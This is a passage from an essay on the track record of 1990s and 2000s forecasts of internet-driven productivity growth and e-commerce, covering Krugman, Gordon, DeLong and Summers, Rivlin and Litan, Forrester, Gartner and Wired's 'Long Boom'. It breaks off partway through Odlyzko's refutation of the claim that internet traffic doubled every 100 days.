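The council's forecasts in the 1970s provide a second test. Productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973. The council's estimate of the trend for the whole economy fell from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. According to Edge and colleagues, economists took about five years to appreciate how large the slowdown was, a delay much like the one in the 1990s.

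The 1980s fit this pattern less well. Edge and colleagues' appendix lists CEA projections of 1.8% to 2.1% for every year from 1983 to 1991, while their rule for extrapolating recent growth gives 1.0% to 1.6%. The council's economists were evidently not using such a rule. They may have expected the decade of slow growth to end, or leaned toward the optimism that any administration prefers in its own budget. Growth averaged 1.5% a year over 1973–95, so the rule would have been more accurate for most of that time.

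A forecaster could react faster by using a higher λ, but at the risk of overshooting. With λ at about 0.22, the rule gives 2.1% in 2000, a little ahead of the slower version, and 3.2% by 2004, nearly two points above what followed. The right value of λ is also uncertain. One estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% confidence interval that includes zero, so economists could not rule out that the trend had never moved.

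Investors apparently recognized the faster productivity trend no sooner than economists did. In Edge and colleagues' model of the economy, people who recognize such a trend immediately expect to be richer later, so they demand a higher return for saving now. Long-term interest rates then rise, and hiring and investment fall sharply. In the late 1990s hiring and investment boomed instead, and yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose only gradually. The model produces a similar boom when people learn slowly. Edge and colleagues cautioned that interest rates also responded to the business cycle and the government's budget, so this is supporting evidence at best. A later paper, *Long-Run Growth Uncertainty*, argued that models in which people learn only about productivity do not produce lasting gaps between expected and actual long-run growth, and that people must also be learning about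 the growth of the wider economy.

Slow learning explains the forecasts of the late 1990s better than those of 2004. By 2004 the panel's forecast was only about half a point below the boom's growth rate. A forecaster who had known the current trend exactly and expected it to last would have forecast 3%, and would have missed by more than the panel did. The error in 2004 was to assume that the trend would last ten years. Edge and colleagues' rule relies on the same assumption, because it treats every change in the trend as permanent until the next one.

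*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a research paper from Australia's central bank, pointed to the same ambiguity. Economists had held very different views of long-run growth within a short time, and all of them had seemed plausible. The paper concluded that the long-run rate must change often, be hard to identify at the time, or both. Better data and methods should improve ten-year forecasts if the rate is only hard to identify. But if it changes every decade or so, even a perfect estimate of current growth will often be a poor guide to the next ten years.

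## What did economists who studied the internet expect?

The SPF panel and the government agencies mostly projected recent growth forward. In the same years, several economists directly studied how much computers and the internet could add to growth. The sceptics among them did not predict the boom, and most of the optimists failed to foresee its end.

### The internet and the fax machine

In June 1998 Paul Krugman, then at MIT, listed some of his own predictions in "Why most economists' predictions are wrong," an article for *Red Herring*, a Silicon Valley business magazine. The one people still quote is that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. The rest of the list appears in *Can economists forecast technological progress?*, a post on the economics blog Digitopoly.

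Krugman was arguing against enthusiasts who relied on Metcalfe's law, which holds that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its membership. For example, 100,000 fax machines allow about ten billion one-way connections. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, so he expected the internet's growth to slow drastically. He also expected the number of IT jobs to level off and then fall, and thought the phrase "information economy" would sound silly within ten years.

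Two of his other predictions had short deadlines, so they can be checked. He said productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998, because the good figures for 1997 were a blip. He also said inflation would probably exceed 3% in 1999. Productivity growth was 3.1% in 1998, and consumer prices rose a little over 2% in 1999.

The inflation forecast failed because the productivity forecast was too low. Krugman noted that wages were rising almost 5% a year and put underlying productivity growth at 1.5% or less, about what the SPF panel expected that winter. If pay rises 5% and output per hour rises 1.5%, labor costs per unit of output rise about 3.5%, and companies eventually raise their prices. If output per hour rises 3%, those costs rise only about 2%.

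David Henderson, an economist who wrote a column for the same magazine, reviewed the list years later and found that one prediction had come true, a rise in the price of many raw materials (Henderson 2010). Krugman conceded in a 2014 interview, which Henderson posted on Econlib, that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT" and had been wrong to doubt that a productivity boom was coming.

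In a 2023 newsletter, nine years after that interview, Krugman again admitted that he had been wrong about the internet petering out, but he questioned how wrong he had been about its economic effect. He looked at growth in labor productivity and TFP over successive 25-year periods and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. He concluded that, by the numbers, the sceptics had won "hands down."

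His predictions about the internet's growth and IT jobs failed, and his prediction about its economic effect is still in dispute. The timing counts against him, because he said the matter would be clear by 2005, and by then the United States had just had nine years of productivity growth averaging 3.1%. Most of the evidence that now favors the sceptics arrived later.

A 25-year growth rate is also a crude test of the internet's effect, because it reflects everything that happened to the economy and averages the boom with the slump. It does show that the internet did not bring the lasting rise in growth that many people had promised. But it can't show that the internet added no more than the fax machine did, because nobody has measured either contribution.

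Krugman's newsletter defended a weaker claim than the one he made in 1998. He compared the internet with the washing machine, which about one in five American households had around 1920 and almost all had, or could use, by 1970. He asked whether broadband had made more difference. Someone could reasonably say that it hadn't and still think his 1998 comparison with the fax machine was absurd.

### A sceptic's changing numbers

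Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who took the pessimistic side of the bet with Brynjolfsson, has been the best-known sceptic for 25 years. His forecasts changed a lot over that time.

In 2000 Gordon compared computers and the internet with the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. Rivlin and Litan reported that he ranked the internet only thirteenth among the major innovations of the past century and claimed that the gains from IT were largely confined to the industry that made it. Some evidence supported him. *The Economist* had found essentially no correlation between industries' spending on IT and their TFP growth. Education and banking had invested heavily, but their TFP growth was low or negative. Rivlin and Litan cautioned that the statistics may have mismeasured what those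 industries produce.

Gordon was also among the economists who attributed much of the acceleration to the business cycle, but he later abandoned this view. In *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation* (2004), he wrote that the figures available at the end of 1999 had justified scepticism, but that data through mid-2003 showed only a negligible cyclical effect in 1995–99.

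By 2003, Gordon had become something of an optimist. In *Exploding Productivity Growth*, he set out to forecast the next twenty years, and the result depended heavily on how much of the past he considered relevant. Productivity had grown 3.46% a year since 2000, and he estimated the current trend at 3.05%. But growth had averaged 2.03% over the previous twenty years and only 1.42% from 1972 to 1995.

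He thought the next two decades would be better than the last two. Oil shocks, high inflation and volatile interest rates had held growth down in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the economy had since become more stable. Computers, software and communications equipment had also begun to reinforce one another in the 1990s, which gave companies more scope to reorganize.

But Gordon did not think growth of 3% would last. Falling profits in 2000–01 had pushed companies to slash costs, and that pressure was already easing. Many of the best uses of networked computers had been found, and devices could not get much smaller and still suit human fingers and eyes. The educational level of American workers had also stopped rising, which he estimated would take about 0.2 percentage points off annual growth. He forecast growth of 2.5% a year for nonfarm private business, the midpoint of his range of 2.2%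 to 2.8%.

The sceptic arrived at this number after studying the technology, the labor force and fifty years of data. The SPF panel's median early in 2004 was the same, although the panel behaved much as if it were updating a running average.

BLS figures put productivity growth from 2003 to 2023 at about 1.7% a year, so his forecast was about 0.8 points too high and the bottom of his range was half a point too high. His reasons for expecting a slowdown have held up better than his number. Later research supported at least two of them, the limits to cost cutting and the exhaustion of the best uses. He also pointed out that his estimate of the trend had risen from 1.64% to 2.76% in six years and could fall just as quickly, which it roughly did.

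His later forecasts were lower. The table gives his central forecasts alongside growth in the nonfarm business sector, both in percent a year. Where a forecast period is unfinished, the growth figure runs to the third quarter of 2026.

| Published | Period | Nonfarm business | Whole economy | Nonfarm business outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2003–23 | 2.5 | 2.0 | about 1.7 |
| 2010 | 2007–27 | 2.05 | 1.7 | 1.7–1.8 so far |
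| 2014 | 25 to 40 years from 2007 | none given | 1.3 | 1.7–1.8 so far |

The second forecast comes from Gordon (2010), *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, a revision of a paper he gave at a conference in 2006. The third comes from Gordon (2014), *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*. Its 1.3% is for the whole economy, while the outcome of 1.7% to 1.8% is for nonfarm business. The whole economy includes government, where the statistics show little or no productivity growth. In his two earlier forecasts, growth was 0.35 to 0.5 points slower for the whole economy than for nonfarm business. Adding that gap to 1.3% gives about 1.65% to 1.8%, so the forecast has been close so far.

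The forecast deserves less credit than that suggests, since he published it early in 2014 and could already see the first six years. Output per hour in the whole economy had grown 1.59% a year from 1972 to 2012. He subtracted 0.27 points because educational attainment was no longer rising as it had, and rounded the result to 1.3%. He didn't need to judge any particular invention, only to assume that the next forty years would be as inventive as the last forty, which had included the whole of the computer age.

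In 2003 Gordon started from the boom's productivity growth rate and adjusted it downward. In 2014 he treated the boom as part of a longer record, in which productivity grew 1.38% a year from 1972 to 1996, 2.54% from 1996 to 2004, and 1.33% from 2004 to 2013.

The paper is better known for a gloomier figure of 0.2% a year, his forecast for growth in the disposable income of the bottom 99% of Americans. That forecast also allows for an aging population, rising inequality and the cost of government debt, so people who quote it as a forecast of productivity, or of what technology can do, are using the wrong figure.

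### The case for a growing share

In August 2001, with technology shares down sharply, two economists made an optimistic case about productivity at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They were Brad DeLong of Berkeley and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had just become president of Harvard. In *The "New Economy"* (2001), DeLong and Summers noted that US productivity had grown about 1% a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, 2% in the mid-1990s and 3% in the late 1990s. They wrote that the next number could be 3, the latest figure, or 2, the average, or 4, if the pattern continued. They expected one of the larger numbers to be right.

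Their argument rests on a piece of growth accounting. Divide the economy into a fast-improving sector and everything else:

π = σ × π_L + (1 − σ) × π_R

Here π is productivity growth in the whole economy, π_L in the leading sector, and π_R in the rest. σ is the share of total spending that goes to the leading sector's products.

Suppose computers and communications take 5% of spending and improve 20% a year, while everything else improves 1% a year. Overall growth is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.95%. If the share doubles to 10%, overall growth rises to 2.9%, even though neither sector is improving any faster. If the share halves, growth falls to about 1.5%.

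The forecast therefore depends on what happens to σ as prices fall. Lighting is the discouraging case. Its real price has fallen a thousandfold in two centuries, yet people don't speak of an illumination revolution. A middle-class urban household now uses more than a hundred times as much light as in 1800, but it spends less than 1% of its income on light instead of about 4%, because people could only use so much.

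DeLong and Summers argued that computers were different because each fall in price had opened up new uses. The earliest machines did arithmetic for the military, and cheaper ones ran payrolls and then airline reservations. Then the spreadsheet, which the designers of earlier machines had not foreseen, brought computers into ordinary offices. If spending grows faster than prices fall, IT's share of national income rises. Estimates by the Federal Reserve economists Steven Oliner and Daniel Sichel seemed to support this. IT capital earned 3.3% of national income in the 1980s and 7.0% by the late 1990s, and its contribution to economic growth rose from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points a year.

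DeLong (2002), in *Do We Have a "New" Macroeconomy?*, used the same argument to make a more specific forecast. He saw good reason to think productivity growth would continue at its then-current, higher rate for at least a decade.

According to Gordon's 2003 paper, IT investment rose from 3.5% of GDP in 1995 to 4.6% in 2000, then fell back to 4.0% by 2003. Improvement also slowed, at least on official price measures. Gordon reported in 2014 that the price of IT equipment, adjusted for performance, was falling 15% a year in 1998 but barely falling by 2012. The argument needed both a rising share and rapid improvement, and neither lasted. DeLong and Summers had said their conclusion would fail if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of circuits on a chip) broke down, or if extra computing power quickly became less useful. But circuits kept getting denser for years after equipment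 prices stopped falling quickly.

The two economists did not say what period their forecasts covered, so how wrong they were depends on the period chosen. Growth averaged about 3.7% a year over the next three years, so 4% was the closest of their three answers. Over ten years it averaged a little above 2.3%, and 2% was the closest. DeLong gave a horizon and put the current rate at 2.5% to 2.7%, which was only a few tenths of a point above the average. But that average combines three very fast years with a much slower period, and the growth he expected to last had already ended by 2006.

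Alice Rivlin, in her commentary on *The "New Economy"*, told the conference that DeLong and Summers had "the wrong credentials" for such a prediction because they were economists. Economists had "abysmal track records" in predicting when technical change would speed up or slow down, or how it would affect productivity. Economists had missed both the slowdown after 1973 and the pickup after 1995.

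Her more specific objection was that the formula covers the wrong part of the economy. She argued that most people will always work in industries that supply things like food, housing, haircuts and medical care, and that the effect of IT depends on how those industries change. Rivlin imagined a world where households already had all the computing power they cared to learn to use, and where more equipment would not help companies because their own organization held them back. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's later finding that American multinationals got more from the same technology than their rivals fits this well.

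Gordon later disputed the idea that nobody can foresee technology. He cited a 1900 *Ladies' Home Journal* article that predicted ready-cooked meals, hot and cold air from spigots, and photographs sent over any distance, as well as strawberries the size of baseballs. Krugman's 1998 article describes a similar set of predictions from 1967, when the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations he thought very likely by 2000, including home computers and pocket telephones. Krugman judged that about a third had arrived, mostly in information processing. But Kahn also expected living standards to double in a third of a century and the working week to shrink to 30 hours.

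Rivlin's complaint was mainly about predicting when a technology would raise output per hour, and by how much. These examples do not answer it. Kahn foresaw much of the computer age and still got the economics wrong.

### Adding up the savings

Rivlin still made a forecast. She and Robert Litan had brought together academics to study the internet's effects, and published the results in *The Economic Payoff from the Internet Revolution* (2001). The studies covered eight sectors that together made up over 70% of GDP. The group worked from the bottom up, starting with what individual companies had saved, and economists have since applied the same method to AI.

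The method has four steps:

1. Find a company that already uses the technology heavily, and estimate how much this has cut its costs.
2. Assume how much of that saving the rest of the industry will achieve.
3. Divide by the number of years this will take, which turns the saving into an annual growth rate.
4. Weight each industry by its size and add up the results.

For manufacturing other than cars, the leading company was Cisco, which makes networking equipment. Cisco dealt with its suppliers over the web and left most of the manufacturing to them. According to Rivlin and Litan, the company estimated that this had cut its costs by more than 5%. Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School assumed that Cisco would stay well ahead of other manufacturers, which would save between 1% and 2% over five years. Doing the same work with 1% fewer inputs is a productivity gain of about 1%, so this comes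 to 0.2% to 0.4% a year.

That is growth within manufacturing. To find what it adds to national growth, we need the size of the savings, which Rivlin and Litan put at $50 billion to $100 billion a year once manufacturers had fully achieved them. US GDP was about $10 trillion, so the savings were worth 0.5% to 1.0% of it. Spread over five years, they would add 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to national productivity growth. (This is more than manufacturing's share of GDP would suggest, because the savings also apply to the materials and parts that manufacturers buy.)

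Rivlin's estimate for the whole economy was 0.25 to 0.5 points a year over the next five years. McAfee's similar figure, 0.2% to 0.4%, covers only one sector. Rivlin and Litan thought savings across the economy could easily exceed $200 billion a year. That is 2% of GDP, or roughly 0.4 points a year for five years, which falls within Rivlin's range.

The other sectors varied widely:

- **Cars.** Charles Fine and Daniel Raff estimated possible savings of about 11% of costs, leaving out dealerships.
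- **Health insurance.** Patricia Danzon and Michael Furukawa looked at the processing of claims. One electronic processor said that a paper claim cost $10 to $15 to handle, against $2 to $4 on its own system, and web-based firms might do it for a few cents. Moving all claims to the web might save $20 billion a year.
- **Retail.** Joseph Bailey expected no significant effect on productivity, since he thought online sales unlikely to pass a tenth of the total in the foreseeable future.

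Fine and Raff cautioned that the savings in the car industry would probably come once and not keep growing. The same is true of the method in general, which estimates how much lower costs will be when everyone has caught up. To turn that gain in the level of productivity into a growth rate, the forecaster has to choose how many years to spread it over. The table shows how much this choice changes annual growth, in percentage points.

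| Total gain in output per hour | Spread over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% (Rivlin's low estimate) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 2.5% (Rivlin's high estimate) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the size of a forecast from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Brookes and Wahhaj (2001), in *The Economic Effects of Business to Business Internet Activity*, treated online trade between companies as a fall in the cost of information. They traced existing estimates of the savings through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so that cheaper steel leads to cheaper cars. They then used the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy to estimate the overall effect, about 5% more output in the major industrial economies in the long run.

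The total gain of 5 percent is two to four times Rivlin's. But if the long run means twenty years, it adds only 0.25 points a year, the bottom of her range of 0.25 to 0.5 points. A gain in output may also differ from a gain in output per hour, since a model may include a change in hours worked.

### Why nobody can say whether the estimates were right

Productivity grew about 2.9% a year from 2001 to 2006, the five years that Rivlin's forecast covered. If the internet added 0.25 to 0.5 points, growth without it would have been about 2.4% to 2.65%. But growth without it might have been 2.9%, meaning the internet added nothing, or 2.0%, meaning it added almost a full point. Nobody knows the true figure, because the official figures do not separate the internet from the rest of IT, and companies were cutting costs hard in the same years.

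Rivlin and Litan saw this problem in advance. They noted that nobody can know how productive companies would have been without the internet, and that the internet could make a real contribution without raising the growth rate. Older sources of growth are always running out, and new ones may only replace them. So even a perfect estimate of the internet's contribution would not have been a forecast of productivity growth.

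Some of the gains also could not show up in the statistics. Rivlin expected much of the benefit to come in health care, government and, eventually, education, where official figures barely capture it. When the internet lets buyers compare prices, sellers' profits may shrink, which benefits customers without raising output per hour.

The Brookings group did well at predicting where the gains would come from. Rivlin expected most of them to come from routine work such as ordering, invoicing, accounting and recruiting, and from better management, especially of supply chains. She expected much less from online shops. This is close to Fernald's later account of the boom, in which companies cut inventories and administration. But the match is partly hindsight, because retail chains had been making these changes with their own computer systems for years before 2001, and the Brookings researchers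 were studying companies that had already made them.

The studies also left out products and businesses that did not yet exist, because their method was to count the savings on work that companies already did. No version of the Cisco calculation could have included the smartphone, social networks or video streaming.

DeLong and Summers did think about new kinds of business, but they misjudged who would profit. They knew that software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, which favors a few giant companies. But they read the crash in technology shares as a sign that barriers to entry were hard to build, and they expected the internet to strengthen competition and reduce profit margins for all but a few companies. One of their examples was the browser, which even Microsoft had not managed to make profitable despite its dominant position. Google later made large profits from a free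 search engine and gave away a browser to protect that business.

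## How accurate were industry analysts and internet enthusiasts?

Market-research firms forecast how much people and companies would buy online. These forecasts are easier to check than estimates of the internet's effect on economic growth, because the Census Bureau has tracked online retail sales since the last quarter of 1999. Most of the forecasts for 2004 were too high. The forecasters correctly predicted that retail sales would grow enormously, but they expected the growth too soon. Some of the grandest claims of the period, including one about internet traffic, were already false when people made them.

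### Online shopping

Forrester, a market research firm, published one of the most specific forecasts. *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999) estimated that Americans would spend $20.2 billion online that year and more than $184 billion in 2004. Forrester multiplied the number of households shopping online by their average yearly online spending. It expected the number of households to grow from 17 million to 49 million, and average spending to rise from $1,167 to $3,738 as people began to buy groceries and other routine goods on the web.

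Online retail sales in 2004 were $71 billion, or 2.0% of all retail sales, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats*. Forrester had forecast 2.6 times that amount.

Part of the gap exists because the Census figure leaves out airline tickets and hotel rooms. The 1999 announcement does not specify whether the $184 billion included travel, but it probably did. InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* (1998) reported that travel was the largest category in Forrester's forecast of the year before. Forrester later surveyed retailers each year with Shop.org, a trade group, and its *Online Retail Sales, Profitability Continue Climb* (2005) put 2004 sales at $141.4 billion with travel and $89.0 billion without.

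The table compares four forecasts with the Census and Forrester counts, in billions of dollars. The Census figures are the bureau's current estimates, taken from the St. Louis Fed's FRED page *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026), and now put 2004 at $70 billion. Forrester's count includes travel. The forecast by Giga Information Group, another research firm, comes from Insurance Journal (2000).

| Forecast | Amount | Census count | Forrester's count | Census count reached the forecast in |
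|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester 1998, for 2003 | 108 | 56 | about 114 | 2006 |
| Forrester 1999, for 2004 | 184 | 70 | 141 | 2011 |
| Giga 2000, for 2004 | 233 | 70 | 141 | 2013 |
| Forrester 2000, for 2005 | 269 | 89 | 176 | 2014 |

Online sales passed $184 billion seven years late by the Census count, but only two years late, in 2006, by Forrester's own. Forrester's *Online Sales To Surpass $200 Billion This Year* (2006) reported $176.4 billion for 2005 and projected $211.4 billion for 2006. The two-year delay is probably the fairer measure of the forecast.

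Forrester's forecasts got worse as the boom went on. Its 1998 forecast was about 5% below its own count, its 1999 forecast 30% above and its 2000 forecast 52% above. Early success may have encouraged the firm. In *Chasing Retail's Tail*, Davis (2000) reports that Jupiter Communications, another research company, made headlines in November 1998 by forecasting $2.3 billion of online holiday sales, and that shoppers then spent even more. A Forrester analyst told Davis that "nobody believed any of this before holiday '98."

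By the autumn of 2000 many online retailers were failing. Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* (2000) quoted an analyst saying they had been "dropping like flies all year." The firm nevertheless raised its estimate of that year's sales by 16%, to $44.8 billion. The Census count for 2000 is $27 billion.

Forrester later lowered its forecasts, projecting nearly $230 billion for 2008, less than it had once expected for 2005. Eventually it forecast too little. APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester* reported a forecast made when sales were about $334 billion a year, but the Census count for 2019 was $554 billion.

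Joseph Bailey's forecast for the Brookings project held up better. He thought online sales were unlikely to pass 10% of retail sales in the foreseeable future. According to Rivlin and Litan, he put the share at about 1% at the beginning of 2000. It reached 10.0% in the first quarter of 2019 and 10.3% in the second, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). That was more than eighteen years after he presented his work at a conference.

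Bailey named no date, so nobody can score his forecast exactly. But it was a good guide for anyone in 2001 who took "foreseeable" to mean ten years, since e-commerce made up only 5.1% of retail sales at the end of 2011. The share has kept rising since, and it jumped from 11.9% to 16.3% in the first months of the pandemic. It was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

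Online retail grew by a larger amount each year but by a smaller percentage. ITIF, a Washington think tank, calculated in *E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022) that the online share of retail sales rose by an average of 0.49 points a year from 1998 to 2019. The yearly gain rose from about 0.3 points in the early 2000s to about 0.9 by the late 2010s. A forecaster who extended the early percentage growth rate would have predicted far too high a share, and one who extended the 2000–2004 trend in a straight line would have expected the share to reach 10% around 2030.

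### Trade between companies

Forecasts for business-to-business trade were much larger. Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* covered sales between US companies. The Census Bureau counted $1.82 trillion in electronic sales by manufacturers and wholesalers in 2004, so the forecast looks about 50% too high.

That comparison makes Forrester look more accurate than it was, because the two numbers measure different things. Forrester counted a sale only if the buyer placed the final order over the internet. The Census Bureau also counted sales over private networks, most of which used electronic data interchange (EDI). EDI is a set of standard formats that let one company's computer send orders and invoices straight to another's, and large companies were using it before the web existed.

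Most of the electronic trade that the bureau could classify went through EDI. In 2004, wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches, sold $452 billion electronically, including $382 billion (85%) through EDI. Among wholesalers of motor vehicles and parts, the share was 98%. The bureau did not ask manufacturers how much they sold through EDI, but the largest share of their electronic sales, 35%, came from makers of cars, aircraft and other transportation equipment.

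If 85% of all business-to-business electronic trade was EDI and none of that EDI crossed the internet, internet trade would have been about $270 billion, a tenth of Forrester's forecast. The true figure was higher, because some companies had begun to send EDI messages over the internet, but nobody counted how many. It must also have been well below $1.82 trillion, the total for business-to-business electronic trade. Forrester's forecast was therefore between one and a half and ten times the true figure, and no published statistic narrows that range.

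Nobody can say exactly how late the forecast $2.7 trillion arrived. Business-to-business electronic trade of all kinds grew 14% from 2003 to 2004, and at that rate it would have reached $2.7 trillion in 2007 or 2008. But much of that trade would have been the same car parts and medicines that companies had long ordered over private networks.

Forrester also wrongly forecast how the trade would happen, and a few more years would not have made it right. It expected the rapid growth of online trade through direct links between pairs of companies to taper off after 2001, and "eMarketplaces," websites where many buyers and sellers would meet through auctions and exchanges, to take 53% of online business trade by 2004. But electronic data interchange (EDI), which is mostly a direct link between companies that already deal with each other, made up 85% of wholesalers' electronic sales in both 2003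 and 2004 and accounted for most of the growth.

GartnerGroup, another research firm, was bolder, forecasting that worldwide business-to-business trade online would grow fiftyfold, from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, according to the trade magazine Datamation. Gartner expected marketplaces to handle $2.71 trillion of the 2004 total.

No official count of world electronic trade exists for 2004, so Gartner's forecast can be checked only roughly. If the United States had half of the world's electronic trade, the world total would have been about $3.6 trillion even counting trade over private networks, half of what Gartner forecast. The one-half share comes from Forrester's *North America Will Lead Global eCommerce To $6.8 Trillion In 2004*, which forecast nearly $3.5 trillion of that total for North America. For Gartner to have been right, other countries would have needed three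 times as much electronic trade as the United States.

These sums also sounded more important to the economy than they were. Gartner's $7.29 trillion was 7% of an expected $105 trillion in total sales, but world GDP in 1999 was only about $32 trillion. Total sales exceed GDP because they count the same goods repeatedly. The steel in a car is counted when the mill sells it, again in the price of the door panel, and again when the carmaker sells the car to a dealer. Moving all of those sales online could save some paperwork at each step, but the value of the online sales doesn't measure new output.

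### Where the numbers came from

Forrester built its $2.7 trillion forecast from interviews with 80 executives at large companies and a model of 13 supply chains that used government and industry data. More than 90% of the firms described plans to buy and sell on the internet. This was good evidence that companies would try online trade but little evidence of how much they would trade, since a firm could carry out its plan by placing one order a year. Forrester analyst Steven Kafka noted that most firms expected to join eMarketplaces without knowing quite how they would take part.

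The retail forecasts relied more on early growth. Davis reported Forrester's estimates of $700 million of online sales in 1996 and $20 billion in 1999, so sales had roughly tripled every year. Forrester assumed slower growth after that, since its $184 billion forecast required about 56% a year. But according to the Census Bureau, online retail sales grew only 26% a year from 2000 to 2004. Over five years, the assumed growth rate makes a large difference to the total. Starting from $20.2 billion, sales reach $184 billion at 56% a year, $109 billion at 40% and $64 billion at 26%.

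Other firms assumed faster growth. ActivMedia Research expected online revenue to grow 150% in 1999 and 138% in 2000, and to exceed $1.3 trillion worldwide by 2003 (Cox, 1999, *Report Projects 1999 E-Commerce Revenues at $95 Billion*).

The analysts also disagreed about current sales. ClickZ's *Maybe the End Can Wait* reported that a survey by Shop.org and the Boston Consulting Group put online retail sales for 1999 at $33.1 billion. Forrester's figure was $20.2 billion. If two forecasters had started from these figures and predicted the same growth rate, one forecast for 2004 would have been 64% higher than the other.

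Forrester justified its high growth forecasts by arguing that more shoppers would draw in more sellers, who would draw in more shoppers. One of its research directors predicted that this spiral would carry online trade upward "regardless of the fate of any particular country, sector, or company." Krugman had attacked similar reasoning in 1998. The feedback was real, but forecasters couldn't infer its speed from its existence. The argument also gave Forrester a reason to treat the failure of online shops in 2000 as irrelevant.

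The firms had something to gain from large numbers, because clients who expected online trade to stay small had less reason to buy their services. Forrester (1999) used the $184 billion figure to advertise a conference for retail executives, and warned that most companies were failing to capture their share of the revenue. Gartner named the operators of online marketplaces as the catalyst for growth shortly before it launched an advisory service about them.

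A firm could also attract attention with a low number. In *Finally, a Conservative Forecast* (2000), the research company eMarketer predicted $1.255 trillion in worldwide business-to-business trade by 2003 and noted that rival forecasts ran from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. A range that wide should have warned clients that nobody knew how large this trade would be.

Forrester's errors fit a habit of projecting something close to recent experience, as the SPF panel did. The firm forecast too much after a few years of explosive growth and too little after a long stretch of steady growth. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this record, because Forrester had the same reasons to exaggerate in 1998, when its forecast was close, and when it forecast too little for 2019.

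### The Long Boom

In 1997 the magazine *Wired* published "The Long Boom," an essay by the futurist Peter Schwartz and the editor Peter Leyden, written as a history of the years 1980 to 2020. In its account, five waves of technology, beginning with personal computers and telecommunications, would combine with open markets to produce 25 years of exceptional growth. World growth would reach 6% a year by 2005, a rate that doubles the economy every 12 years.

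World output has grown roughly 3% to 3.5% a year since 1997, depending on how economists convert currencies, so it took more than twenty years to double. Growth came closest to the essay's figure in the mid-2000s, at a little over 5% on the higher measure, and then fell in the financial crisis. The average since 1997 is similar to the 3% that Schwartz and Leyden gave for most of the period from the 1970s to the early 1990s.

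Some of the enthusiasts' near-term forecasts were good. They expected the US government to adopt a new way of measuring growth by 2000, and it began counting software as investment in late 1999. They expected rising tax revenue to end the budget deficit by about 2000, and it briefly did. They forecast $10 billion in online sales by 2000, but the Census count for that year is $27 billion, so they were too cautious about the spread of online shopping, though far too optimistic about its effect on growth.

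Schwartz and Leyden wrote that their story was "not a prediction, but a scenario," and a sidebar listed ten developments that could cut the boom short. Belshaw's *WIRED magazine predicts the 21st century... in 1997* lists several, including tension between China and the United States, new technologies that "turn out to be a bust," and a Russia run by kleptocrats. Another of the ten was an uncontrollable plague.

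The essay gave no probabilities for the ten risks in its sidebar. If each had a 10% chance of happening over 25 years, and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all ten would be only about 35%. At 20% each, it would be about 11%. Under either assumption, the boom was less likely than not.

Readers often met the essay without this caution. The magazine sold reprints with an advertisement that stated as fact that the world was in the early stages of an unprecedented global boom. The advertisement's text appears in *What hath Wired wrought?*, a message by valis (1998). In 1999 Schwartz and Leyden expanded the essay into a book with Joel Hyatt, and a review in Knowledge at Wharton quoted their vision of "sustainable growth rates of between 4% and 6%." The reviewer praised them for not waffling and wrote that theirs was not a book of predictions.

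Dave Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, objected that pairing a scenario with a list of possible spoilers builds deniability into the prediction. He quoted Leyden's later verdict that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form and "still did not stop the overarching story." Leyden's evidence was the growth in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion, the rise of China and a sixfold increase in the Dow Jones index. That evidence did not include the growth rate of the world economy, the one number in the essay that would have settled the matter. Leyden has since forecast a "Long Boom Squared" for 2025 to 2050 and has written in similar terms about AI.

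An unlikely scenario can be useful because it helps people think about what they would do if it happened. "The Long Boom" would have done this better if it had also worked out a bad scenario in detail, instead of leaving its ten spoilers to a sidebar.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and officials repeatedly claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. The claim was about current traffic, so people could have checked it at the time. Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs did so in *Internet growth* and found that traffic on the main US networks had been doubling about once a year since 1997. Traffic had grown at the faster rate only briefly, in 1995 and 1996.

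He showed with simple arithmetic that the claim was impossible:

1. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, and almost 17 million-fold in the six years from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000.
2. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. The government funded it, so its traffic was well recorded.
3. Growth at the claimed rate would have taken this to about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000.
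4. Shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate for the whole world, that is about 1.5 million bits per second for each person, day and night.
5. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

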